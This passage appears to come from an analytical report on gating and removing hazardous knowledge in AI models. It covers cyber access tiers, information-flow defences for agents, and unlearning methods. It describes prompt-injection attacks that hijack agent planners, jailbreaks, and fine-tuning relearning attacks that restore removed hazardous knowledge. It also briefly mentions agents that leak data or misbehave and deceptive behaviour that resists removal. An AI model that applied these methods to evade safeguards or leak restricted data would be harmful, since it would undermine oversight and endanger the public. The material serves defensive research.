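| Required controls | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced every seven days | Also phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Also single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
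| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals prove who they are with a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie. Organisations add their registration details, and everyone describes their security work. For Red Team Access, a company's in-house team also has to document its security programme, show that its members are competent, and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves each test in advance. A testing firm can qualify with one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, for finding a flaw.

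Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier: mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. The programme also loosens safeguards for only one compartment of the lattice, cyber, so a cleared hacking team gets no extra access to virology knowledge.

Members must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can take part without data retention if they use the models only internally. Anthropic is also preparing a service that will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

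An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that an organisation might not get access if its main business is outside defence, if Anthropic can't confirm who it is, or if it operates in a country where someone could divert the model's abilities or the law could compel it to share access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Higher tiers have stricter requirements, and Anthropic reviews every applicant for Specialized Access together with the US government. After approval, it may narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

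*Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a test of the tiers on 50 tasks from a benchmark called CyScenarioBench. For a user outside the programme, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access they blocked 46. With Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. So on these tasks the gate did not reduce what a cleared red team could do, and no method of removing the knowledge from the model could match that. However, the test assumed that each user's tier was correct, so it measured whether the system treats the tiers differently, not whether the right people are in each one.

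### OpenAI's programmes and the government's lists

AppSec Santa (2026), a software security site, reports that OpenAI also restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders on 30 April, through a scheme named Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, from May 2026, announced two ways to get access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research. Developers of defensive tools, such as early outbreak detection systems, can apply for sponsored access from anywhere in the world. Selected US government and allied partners with approved public health or biodefence missions can also request access. Early participants include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development.

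Anthropic's published requirements concern the applicant's identity, record and computer security. In its announcement, OpenAI focuses instead on the project and its public benefit, and promises safety, security and accountability controls without listing them. OpenAI's approach is closer to the "why" in Wybitul's argument, but a project description is easier to fake than a certificate.

In June 2026 the US government took over some decisions about who could use new AI models. Days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had withdrawn both to comply with a directive from President Trump that blocked foreign nationals from using them. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI announced it would release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to roughly 20 customers approved by the administration. Hours later, Anthropic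 said the government would let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, was still offline.

These lists were basic access tiers, but they lacked most of what Wybitul proposed. They controlled access to a whole model rather than a category of knowledge, and officials had not finished developing the vetting framework set up by an executive order. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.

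### What Glasswing has achieved

The best evidence that gated access helps defenders comes from Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and gave selected organisations early use of Anthropic's Mythos models. Its aim was to secure important software before other providers offered equally strong models, which Anthropic expected within six to twelve months. Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reported that the project grew in June from around 50 partners to about 200, and that the new partners were based in more than 15 countries.

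Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software had found 5,500 more by October. Defenders or Anthropic had rated over 33,000 of the total as high or critical in severity. A model with no knowledge of exploitation would presumably have found far fewer, so these figures are evidence that removing that knowledge would make it harder for defenders to find vulnerabilities.

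The figure comes from a survey that only some of the partners answered. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, which is reasonable if the other partners did about as well. But the partners with the most to report may have been the most likely to reply. The figure also counts only flaws found, so it doesn't show how many the partners have fixed, how many they would have found with older tools, or whether keeping the model from everyone else slowed any attacker.

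Outsiders can check only a small part of the work. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public ledger covers open-source software and omits flaws that partners like Microsoft quietly patch in their own products. The public results are unimpressive so far. On 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid*, 2026). The ledger marked 217 as fixed.

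VulnCheck, a security company, treats that number as a failure in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September, against 1,668 duplicates. Its own search found 442 CVE entries credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, so the ledger probably understates the project's results. Attackers are known to have used two of the 442.

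Much of the delay comes after discovery. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic blamed a shortage of people to validate findings, and that it has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for all findings. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, reviewed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Anthropic (2026), announcing a broader effort to help defenders, acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

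Other results are better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times the count for a previous release, according to a newsletter from the legal technology firm HaystackID. The research group Epoch AI found that June's count of high- and critical-severity entries in the CVE list was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's figure is independent of Anthropic's survey, but it covers everyone's discoveries, including those made with other models.

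The slow repairs matter more to the argument about gating than the disputed totals do. Restricting a model gives defenders a head start, which helps only if they fix flaws before attackers get comparable tools. The rise in duplicates may mean that other people are already finding the same flaws.

### Surveillance and exclusion

Identity checks link users' real names to their sensitive questions. The French trade publication LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as an exchange in which specialists accept closer monitoring to get models without the filters. A virologist's questions could reveal unpublished research, and a security team's could reveal exactly where its employer is vulnerable, so the provider's logs would be an attractive target for thieves.

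Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and tools that analyse usage without exposing individual conversations. Anthropic's planned customer-controlled storage would also help in part. Neither removes the tension between privacy and safety, because much of the safety depends on the logs. Identity checks deter misuse largely because it can be traced back to the user. The exemption from data retention is therefore a concession to organisations that Anthropic has particular reason to trust.

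Verification can also shut out honest researchers whose countries do not issue the right certificates. Wybitul proposes that providers work with regional authorities and, in the meantime, approve these researchers manually. Current practice varies. Anyone with a paid plan and a suitable ID can apply for Defense Access, and OpenAI accepts biodefence applications from any country. However, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, and the June directive excluded people for being foreign.

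This objection is weaker when gating is compared with removal, because a researcher in an excluded country who meets a refusal is no worse off than if the model had never learned the subject. The researcher is disadvantaged only relative to rivals elsewhere who do get the answer. That could still be serious for public health, because an outbreak may well begin in a country whose laboratories have trouble qualifying.

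### Borrowed and broad clearances

Passing a check is evidence about an applicant on the day they apply. Afterwards, someone may steal the login, an employee may lend it to a friend, or the applicant may turn out to have lied. Most of Anthropic's required controls address theft. Keys that expire within a week limit how long a thief can use them, and from 15 December Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. Requiring company devices and capping the number of users make lending harder.

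Anthropic also restricts resale. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model to serve its customers. Customers of an approved service receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and never prompt the model themselves. Without that rule, the firm could become a confused deputy, using its own clearance to answer questions from people who have none.

Deliberate deception is harder to stop. Organisations attest to many of the controls themselves, and some of the evidence is becoming easier to produce. A single recent CVE credit can support a testing firm's application, and generally available models may search source code for flaws, so a dishonest firm could use the public model to gain a credit that supports its application for the restricted one. Anthropic warns that meeting a listed criterion does not guarantee approval. Even so, these checks establish who someone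 is much better than why they are asking, and Wybitul's argument depends on both. The checks also clear the people but not the agent working for them, which may misuse a valid clearance.

Tiers are also broad. On Anthropic's Team plans, approval applies to every user in the organisation, including those who have nothing to do with security. If the biosecurity laboratory had such a plan for virology, the accounts department would have the same access as the virologists. Larger customers can assign a tier to a particular role or workspace, and Anthropic advises them to treat each grant like any other privileged access. This narrows who has the clearance but not what it covers. Someone who needs to analyse one piece of malware still gets the whole tier, whereas Wybitul's components or a capability token for a single document would release much less. Finer divisions would mean more applications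 and more classifier mistakes, so tiers have to stay somewhat broad if people are going to use the system.

### Who decides who is legitimate

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access has made AI companies a new centre of power, because they help to decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm that fails to qualify may lose business to one that does. If Anthropic turns a firm down, the firm can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic would also decide the new application.

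Giving the government the decision does not obviously help. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said of the June lists that officials were choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action that took Fable offline.

Defenders of tiers can reply that removal is also a company's decision. A developer that filters virology out of its training data makes that decision for every virologist, and nobody can apply for an exception. Published criteria at least give a rejected applicant a basis for challenging the decision, and Anthropic's programme is much better than the June lists in this respect. Providers could reduce their discretion further by relying on outside bodies. Anthropic already accepts accreditations and professional certificates from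 other organisations, although it makes the final decision itself.

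## Tracking labelled information through an AI agent

Even if the biosecurity laboratory vets its staff, their agent may still leak restricted material. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, measured how often agents mishandle sensitive data when nobody is attacking them. The study gave agents built on three unnamed models 12 ordinary tasks, such as welcoming new employees and processing a refund. One task was much like the literature agent's Friday summary: the agent had to publish a progress report based on internal sources that also contained access tokens and personal data.

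Each institute ran every task ten times per model in its own test environment. Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, environment and set of tasks. These figures make the leakage look worse than it was because they count mistakes of every kind. In one environment, the best model made no data-handling errors on the six Singaporean tasks, yet over 40% of its runs contained some other mistake. But on the six Korean tasks, only 36.5% to 60.0% of runs were free of data-handling errors.

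In information-flow control, ordinary software around the model makes these decisions instead of the model. The software keeps a label for everything the agent reads and blocks any tool call that is not allowed under those labels.

### How FIDES works

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft design that several later systems build on. It starts from the usual agent loop. A language model called the planner reads the conversation so far and either requests a tool call or writes a final reply. If it requests a call, the software makes the call, adds the result to the conversation and queries the planner again. FIDES adds labels to this loop:

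1. Each tool result comes with a label, or with a separate label for each field. The sender of an email can therefore have a different label from the body.
2. The software keeps a label for the planner's context, which is the join of the labels of everything in it. The context starts out as trusted and public.
3. Whatever the planner writes, including a request for a tool call, takes the label of its context.
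4. Before making a call, the software compares the labels with the policy for that tool. If they break the policy, it doesn't make the call.

Each label has an integrity part, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality part, which can be a list of permitted readers. A policy might allow a bank transfer only from a trusted context, or allow an email only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. The second policy would stop the literature agent from emailing restricted virology to a stranger, even if hidden instructions in a preprint had taken over the planner.

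With only these four steps, the agent can do much less once it opens a restricted or untrusted document. FIDES therefore stores any result that would raise the context's label and shows the planner only a variable name, such as "report 1". The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading the result, and the check before that call uses the result's label.

When a task requires reading the variable's contents, the planner can send the variable to a quarantined model, a second language model that has no tools and runs separately from the planner. The programmer Simon Willison had proposed this arrangement, known as the dual LLM pattern, in 2023. The quarantined model's answer goes into a new variable that keeps the original's restrictions. Hidden instructions in the contents may still corrupt its answer, but the quarantined model can't act on them, and the planner never sees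 them.

Suppose a member of staff asks the literature agent to summarise a restricted report and find public papers on the same topic. The planner fetches "report 1", sends it to the quarantined model and gets back "summary 1", labelled (restricted, {virology}). The planner may send the summary to the member of staff but not to the website. Its own context is still (public, {}), so it can also search a public journal, which it could not do if it had read the report. But it has to take its search terms from the request, since the report's contents are not in its context.

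If the planner needs to know the contents before it can choose its next step, it can open the variable and accept the higher label. It can also ask the quarantined model for a limited type of answer, such as yes or no. FIDES records the type in the label, and a policy can let the planner act on a yes-or-no answer because one bit is too short to contain an instruction. This works better against hidden instructions than against leaks, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one item from about a million.

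FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of steps, protected data has no effect on what reaches public places. It does not guarantee noninterference, so implicit flows can still leak information, for example if the agent emails a contractor only when a restricted report mentions a certain virus. Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference because it would essentially stop an agent from writing anywhere public after any tool call that might read protected data.

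### FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, along with attacks that plant instructions in the data. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none against FIDES with them on. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

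| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Adding labels and checks to the ordinary agent cut its average score across the four environments from about 84% to 42%. FIDES averaged 50%, and using OpenAI's o1 reasoning model increased FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks from 8 points to 16. FIDES did worse on travel, where the policies allowed many tools to run even after the agent had read untrusted data, so hiding that data brought little benefit. GPT-4o also had trouble using the variables.

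The figure of zero successful attacks depends partly on how the researchers set up and scored the test. They labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, which guaranteed that the labels were correct. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. The researchers inspected such cases by hand and attributed them to scoring errors, actions that the policy allowed, or altered text that broke no policy.

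A bigger limitation for hazardous knowledge is that FIDES hid data in these tests only if it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. The benchmark is therefore good evidence about instructions hidden in untrusted data, but it hardly tests whether an agent can work usefully with secrets that are hidden from it.

### Why the labels keep rising

In FIDES, everything the planner writes takes the label of everything in its context. This is often too cautious, because an answer may depend on only one of ten documents. But a language model mixes all its inputs, so nobody can reliably tell which of them affected a given sentence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer security researchers, lists identifying those inputs as an open research problem. As a partial remedy, Costa and colleagues mention estimating which messages influenced an answer and then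 regenerating the answer from those messages alone.

The result is label creep, which can make an agent useless within days. Suppose the literature agent's planner reads a restricted report each day, each with its own list of permitted readers. The agent may then share its writing only with people who are on every list so far.

| Day | Readers of that day's report | People the agent may still answer |
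|---|---|---|
| Monday | Ana, Ben, Chen | Ana, Ben, Chen |
| Tuesday | Ben, Chen, Dana | Ben, Chen |
| Wednesday | Chen, Dana | Chen |
| Thursday | Ana, Dana | Nobody |

By Thursday the agent can't tell Ana about Monday's report, even though she is allowed to read it. The staff could start a new conversation, but then the agent would lose everything it had learned that week.

### Planning around the labels

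The planner in FIDES has no access to the policies, so it may open a variable and leave itself unable to finish the task. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES to avoid this (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026). PRUDENTIA gives its planner the labels and policies, and requires it to justify opening a variable before doing so. The planner can also ask the user to vouch for an untrusted document once, instead of asking for approval of each later action.

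With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users declassify a whole document in the same way, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation. PRUDENTIA therefore helps the literature agent more with preprints than with restricted reports.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) has the planner write its whole plan before any tool runs. The plan is a short program with six kinds of step, including tool calls, branches and loops. It provides the list of branches that Denning's method for catching implicit flows needs and that a language model lacks. A checker works out the label of every step in advance, taking account of any condition that decides whether the step will run. If a step breaks a policy, SPA rejects the plan and does not let the planner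 revise it.

SPA also stores results for later requests. The planner receives only a description of each stored result, and the result keeps its original label when a plan retrieves it. The literature agent could therefore start a new week with an unrestricted context and still use last week's restricted notes.

Label checks cut the share of AgentDojo tasks that SPA completed with GPT-5.4 nano from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, the share fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. The checks had little left to prevent, because only four of 949 attacks on the original benchmark succeeded without them, apparently because planning first had stopped almost all the others. Most of the rejected plans passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input, so these results are also little evidence of how well the checks protect secrets. Girrens and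 Wang acknowledge that the attack barely tests malicious data that lies dormant until a later request.

### Labels on files and commands

Many agents work through a shell, which runs typed commands. Software can't reliably predict what a command will do, because the command may start other programs and open files that it doesn't name. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a shell that monitors each command as it runs. The shell records each file the command opens and each server it contacts, and joins their labels into one label for the whole command. It holds back changes to files until the command has finished and passed a check. It checks network requests before sending them, since they can't be taken back once a server has received them. Labels stay attached to files after the session ends.

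Kim and colleagues ran FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and compared it with a sandbox that did not track labels and so needed approval far more often. An idealised approver who made no mistakes answered the requests. FLOWSH completed 88.2% of runs with 1.2 approvals per completed task, while the sandbox completed 96.1% with 6.7. On Terminal-Bench, a harder set of command-line tasks, FLOWSH completed 67.8% with 0.4 approvals per completed task, while the sandbox completed 77.5% with 9.7. Real approvers are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate.

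With nobody to approve exceptions, FLOWSH completed 58.8% of the office runs and blocked all 40 attacks. The test was demanding because it gave the attacker complete control of the model's output once the hidden instructions had reached the model. However, FLOWSH completed only 22.2% of runs on tasks that involved both untrusted and confidential data. The literature agent does this kind of task, since it reads unvetted preprints alongside restricted reports.

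An agent may also hand work to other agents. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), an agent must act by writing code that passes an automatic check before it runs. The agent can give other agents stricter rules than its own but not looser ones, so it can't escape a restriction by delegating.

### A model as declassifier

A person or a program has to decide whether the Friday summary is safe to publish, since its writer has read restricted reports. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar job to a language model in FLOWSEAL, a system that protects private records from outsiders who try to persuade an agent to reveal them. Software intercepts every outgoing message. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient isn't authorised, an isolated model compares the message with those records and answers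 "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". This model never sees the agent's conversation, which makes it harder for an outsider to influence.

FLOWSEAL leaked between 0% and 3.3% of protected items across the tests. Against one attack, it reduced leakage from 52.2% to 0.5%. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences.

Shim and colleagues also prove that protected information can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the isolated model wrongly answers "SAFE". The proof is useful because it narrows the problem to one component, but that component is a language model, which makes mistakes. A leak rate of 0.5% might be acceptable for calendar entries but is much less acceptable for a method that could help someone cause mass harm. The laboratory could still use such a model to screen drafts before they reach the biosafety officer.

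### What each system trusts

These guarantees all depend on correct labels and policies. The table lists what else must work as intended for each system.

| System | Other trusted parts |
|---|---|
| FIDES and PRUDENTIA | The user, the planner's model and the tools or their descriptions |
| SPA | The user's request, and the settings that connect tool names to actual programs |
| FLOWSH | The model, the tool descriptions and the user's computer outside the sandbox |
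| FLOWSEAL | The agent, the tools and the isolated model's verdicts |

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats a program. FIDES comes closer to this than the table suggests, because its checks run outside the planner. A misbehaving planner could not simply email labelled data to a forbidden recipient, though it could leak information through its choice of tool calls.

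Trusting the user is a bigger problem for access tiers. The policy that Kim and colleagues tested lets an agent send confidential data to any server if the agent has read only trusted material. PRUDENTIA has a similar exception. The reasoning is that a disclosure made without an attacker's influence is probably deliberate. That may suit a company worried about outsiders, but it would let a dishonest member of the laboratory's staff publish restricted virology. An administrator can remove the exception from FLOWSH, though this would probably lead to more approval requests.

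FIDES also treats replies to the user as harmless by default and checks only tool calls. A provider with access tiers would need to check replies too, since they are the most direct way for an uncleared user to get hazardous knowledge. The FIDES design allows for this, and SPA already redacts any part of a reply that the user may not see.

### The model's own knowledge has no label

FIDES works out the label of each model response from the conversation and the descriptions of the available tools:

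label(response) = label(conversation) ⊕ label(tool descriptions)

The weights do not appear in this formula because Costa and colleagues assume that the model is public. This assumption is reasonable for a company's private emails. The model was presumably never trained on them, so it can reveal their contents only after reading them in its context, where they are labelled.

Hazardous knowledge may already be in the weights, which have a label of their own under Denning's rule. The formula then needs another term:

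label(response) = label(conversation) ⊕ label(tool descriptions) ⊕ label(weights)

Suppose an uncleared user asks the literature agent a virology question, and the agent answers from memory without opening a document. The conversation and the tool descriptions are both (public, {}), so FIDES labels the answer (public, {}) and lets it through. If the weights contain restricted virology, the full formula gives

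(public, {}) ⊕ (public, {}) ⊕ (restricted, {virology}) = (restricted, {virology})

and the user should not have received the answer. Every check worked as designed, but none of them covered the model's own knowledge.

The later systems have the same gap. In SPA, anything the planner writes directly into a plan takes the label of the user's request, so SPA would treat a dangerous protocol written from memory as no more sensitive than the request. FLOWSEAL's isolated model compares messages with the protected records that the agent has read, so it has no record to compare with a fact that the agent remembers.

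Including the weights in the formula would close the gap, but it would also restrict every answer, even harmless ones. The provider could then use a classifier to declassify answers one at a time. This is harder than FLOWSEAL's task because nobody has a list of what the weights contain, so the classifier has to recognise hazardous material by its content. Alternatively, the provider could confine the virology to separate parts of the model, each with its own label.

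The provider could also try to keep restricted virology out of the model's weights, so that it would be correct to treat them as public. With a model trained on filtered data, like those of O'Brien and colleagues, most of the virology in an answer would have to come from labelled documents, which systems like FIDES can control.

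## The case for removing knowledge from the weights

Gating leaves hazardous knowledge in the model, so safety depends on safeguards such as an accurate classifier, an honest applicant or a correct label. Supporters of removal would rather the model not have the knowledge at all. If the literature agent ran on a model that had never learned dangerous virology, neither a clever prompt nor hidden instructions in a preprint could extract a protocol from its memory. The provider could let anyone use the model without checking their identity. An agent that misbehaved by itself would also have less hazardous knowledge to use.

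These benefits depend on the knowledge really being gone, which is hard to achieve in a model that has already learned it.

### Open and stolen weights

The case for removal is strongest when someone else has the weights. They can run the model without the provider's gates, but any knowledge missing from the weights is also missing from their copy.

O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A gate on a closed model may therefore work for only about a year before an open model of similar ability is available without one. Developers of open models could extend that time by keeping the same knowledge out of their models, but they can't do it by gating.

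A closed model is in the same position if its weights are stolen. A provider that gates access to a knowledgeable model is relying on nobody copying its weights while the knowledge in them is still dangerous. Removing the knowledge makes the provider much less reliant on this.

However, attackers can choose among models. Llama 4 Maverick already answers most of the WMDP biology questions correctly, so removing or gating virology knowledge in one new model does little to stop someone who can download another. Removal helps most when the new model would otherwise contain hazardous knowledge that existing open models lack, or when most developers adopt it.

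O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for removal in closed models. If a model still can't answer after many kinds of tampering, that is strong evidence that it lacks the knowledge. A refusal, or a low score from a model that may have recognised the test, is much weaker evidence. Fine-tuning a model to answer partly solves this problem, because the training pushes the model to use whatever it knows.

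### How RMU works

Retraining a large model is expensive, so many researchers have looked for ways to remove knowledge from a finished one. They usually compare these methods with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 alongside WMDP.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (and have nothing to do with capability tokens). Each layer of the model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, for the next layer to use. RMU changes some of the weights so that hazardous text produces useless activations, while other text produces the same activations as before. The developer supplies a forget set of documents about the unwanted subject and a retain set of ordinary documents. Training then minimises a loss with two parts:

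loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

forget loss = average over the forget set of Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over the retain set of Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

The sums are over the tokens t in a text, where h(t) is the token's activations in the model being trained and h₀(t) is its activations in the original model. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push the activations along it, and α sets the balance between the two losses. The forget loss is small only if every token of hazardous text produces nearly the same meaningless activations, which give later layers little usable information. The retain loss penalises any change in how the model processes everything else.

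In 2024, unlearning looked like a solution. Models treated with RMU, an unlearning method, scored close to random guessing on the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge and kept most of their general knowledge. Existing jailbreaks, or prompts written to get around a safeguard, reportedly failed against them.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that some of those jailbreaks worked after all when applied carefully. They also fine-tuned RMU models on just 10 examples unrelated to hazardous subjects, which restored most of the hazardous capabilities. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and the fine-tuning must have undone whatever was blocking it.

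Researchers call this kind of short training run a relearning attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested one on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. RMU lowered the model's score on a selection of WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, and the attack raised it back to 54.6%. In this experiment, RMU also cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 65.1% to 52.8%. RMU probably causes such damage because it scrambles activations indiscriminately, even though hazardous and ordinary knowledge overlap inside the model (*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, 2025).

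### Suppression and removal

A model can stop giving an answer without losing the knowledge behind it. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish three levels:

- Behavioural suppression: the model no longer gives the answer to ordinary prompts.
- Representation-level attenuation: the model's internal traces of the knowledge are weaker but still present.
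- True forgetting: the model is equivalent to one that the developer retrained without the forget set.

Researchers who reviewed families of unlearning methods argue that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, because a determined attacker may have the weights. None of the families they reviewed achieves it.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the strict version of this standard. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce slightly different weights each time. Exact unlearning requires the unlearned weights to have the same probability distribution as weights trained without the forget set, so matching answers on a finite list of prompts is not enough. The requirement is much like noninterference applied to training data.

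Checking this directly would mean retraining the model, which is the expense that unlearning is supposed to avoid. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a more practical test:

1. Choose a set of facts that are independent, so that learning some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
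3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the facts.
4. Ask it about the remaining facts, which the fine-tuning never mentioned.

If the facts are gone, the score in step 4 should stay low. If it rises, the answers must have come from the weights, because the attack did not supply them.

Deeb and Roger express the result as a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts divided by the original model's, both measured after the same fine-tuning. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was above 88% for every method they tested. A model that had lost the facts completely could still guess, so its recovery rate would not be zero. If the original model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly, guessing should still get 25%, a recovery rate of about 42%. Even when Deeb and Roger made the unlearning strong enough to badly damage other knowledge, fine-tuning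 restored most of the accuracy.

However, the attack could not recover invented birthdays that the researchers had taught a model by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn. Facts added by fine-tuning may therefore be much easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. Hazardous knowledge normally comes from pretraining, so benchmarks built on invented facts probably make unlearning look more effective than it is.

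### Why the knowledge comes back so quickly

Xiao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the directions along which activations vary from one hazardous text to another. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many texts share them. Unlearning made most of its changes along those directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of each change. Under a simplified model of training, the share of a change that an attack reverses along one direction is roughly

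recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−k σ² T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of attack steps and k is a constant. Suppose kσ² is 0.5 for a dominant direction and 0.005 for a minor one. After ten steps the attack has reversed 99% of the change along the dominant direction but only 5% of the change along the minor one.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning, therefore removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. Combined with two other recent techniques, it did well on Deeb and Roger's test. The attack raised the cybersecurity score from 25.9% to 31.6% and the biology score from 22.8% to 26.4%. MMLU barely changed. Much of the improvement came from the other techniques, which held the cybersecurity score to 37.2% without the new method. Adding the new method to plain RMU achieved little, as the score still rebounded to 53.9%.

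*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (Li, Li et al., 2026) argues instead that unlearning often turns previously inactive weights into suppressors, which hold down the hazardous answer while the weights that produce it stay intact. Further training easily disturbs these suppressors. The paper's method, FDCU, limits how much training can change weights that were not already contributing to the answer, so it has to alter the weights that were.

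### Attempts at durable unlearning

A result of this kind means little unless we know how much further training the attacker used (the attack budget). Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, built the attack into the unlearning. MUDMAN trains a copy of the model on the hazardous material, uses that copy to work out which changes would remove the knowledge, and makes only those that don't harm the model's other abilities. Retraining the copy is meant to reactivate dormant knowledge so that the method can find it. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) tried something similar on a tendency to deceive, which is a behaviour rather than a body of knowledge.

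| Method | Model | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUDMAN, 2025 | Up to 1 billion weights | A fixed amount of fine-tuning on biology text | Did 40% better than an earlier durable method, TAR |
| Minor Component Unlearning with two other techniques, 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning on 80% of the facts, testing on the rest | WMDP biology rose from 22.8% to 26.4% |
| FDCU, 2026 | Qwen2.5-3B | Fine-tuning on 20% of the forget set | WMDP biology rose from 30.9% to 31.5% |
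| Hardened removal of deception, 2026 | QwQ | 10 examples, then 25 | Deception in about 4% of answers after 10, about 85% after 25 |

The middle two results are much better than anything from 2024, but most of these attacks are small. The jump from 4% to 85% between 10 and 25 examples also shows how sharply a defence can fail just beyond the attack size its designers tested. MUDMAN's result needs particular care because its designers chose the settings through hundreds of trials that all ended with the same fine-tuning stage, so they tuned the method to resist the attack they then measured. They recommend Deeb and Roger's test as a next step but did not run it.

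Attackers can also tune their training settings. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that once the researchers varied these settings enough, none of the well-known unlearning methods they tried could prevent relearning. The paper came out before FDCU and Minor Component Unlearning, so it doesn't refute them, but it is a good reason to wait for independent attacks before relying on either.

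### The Deep Ignorance experiment

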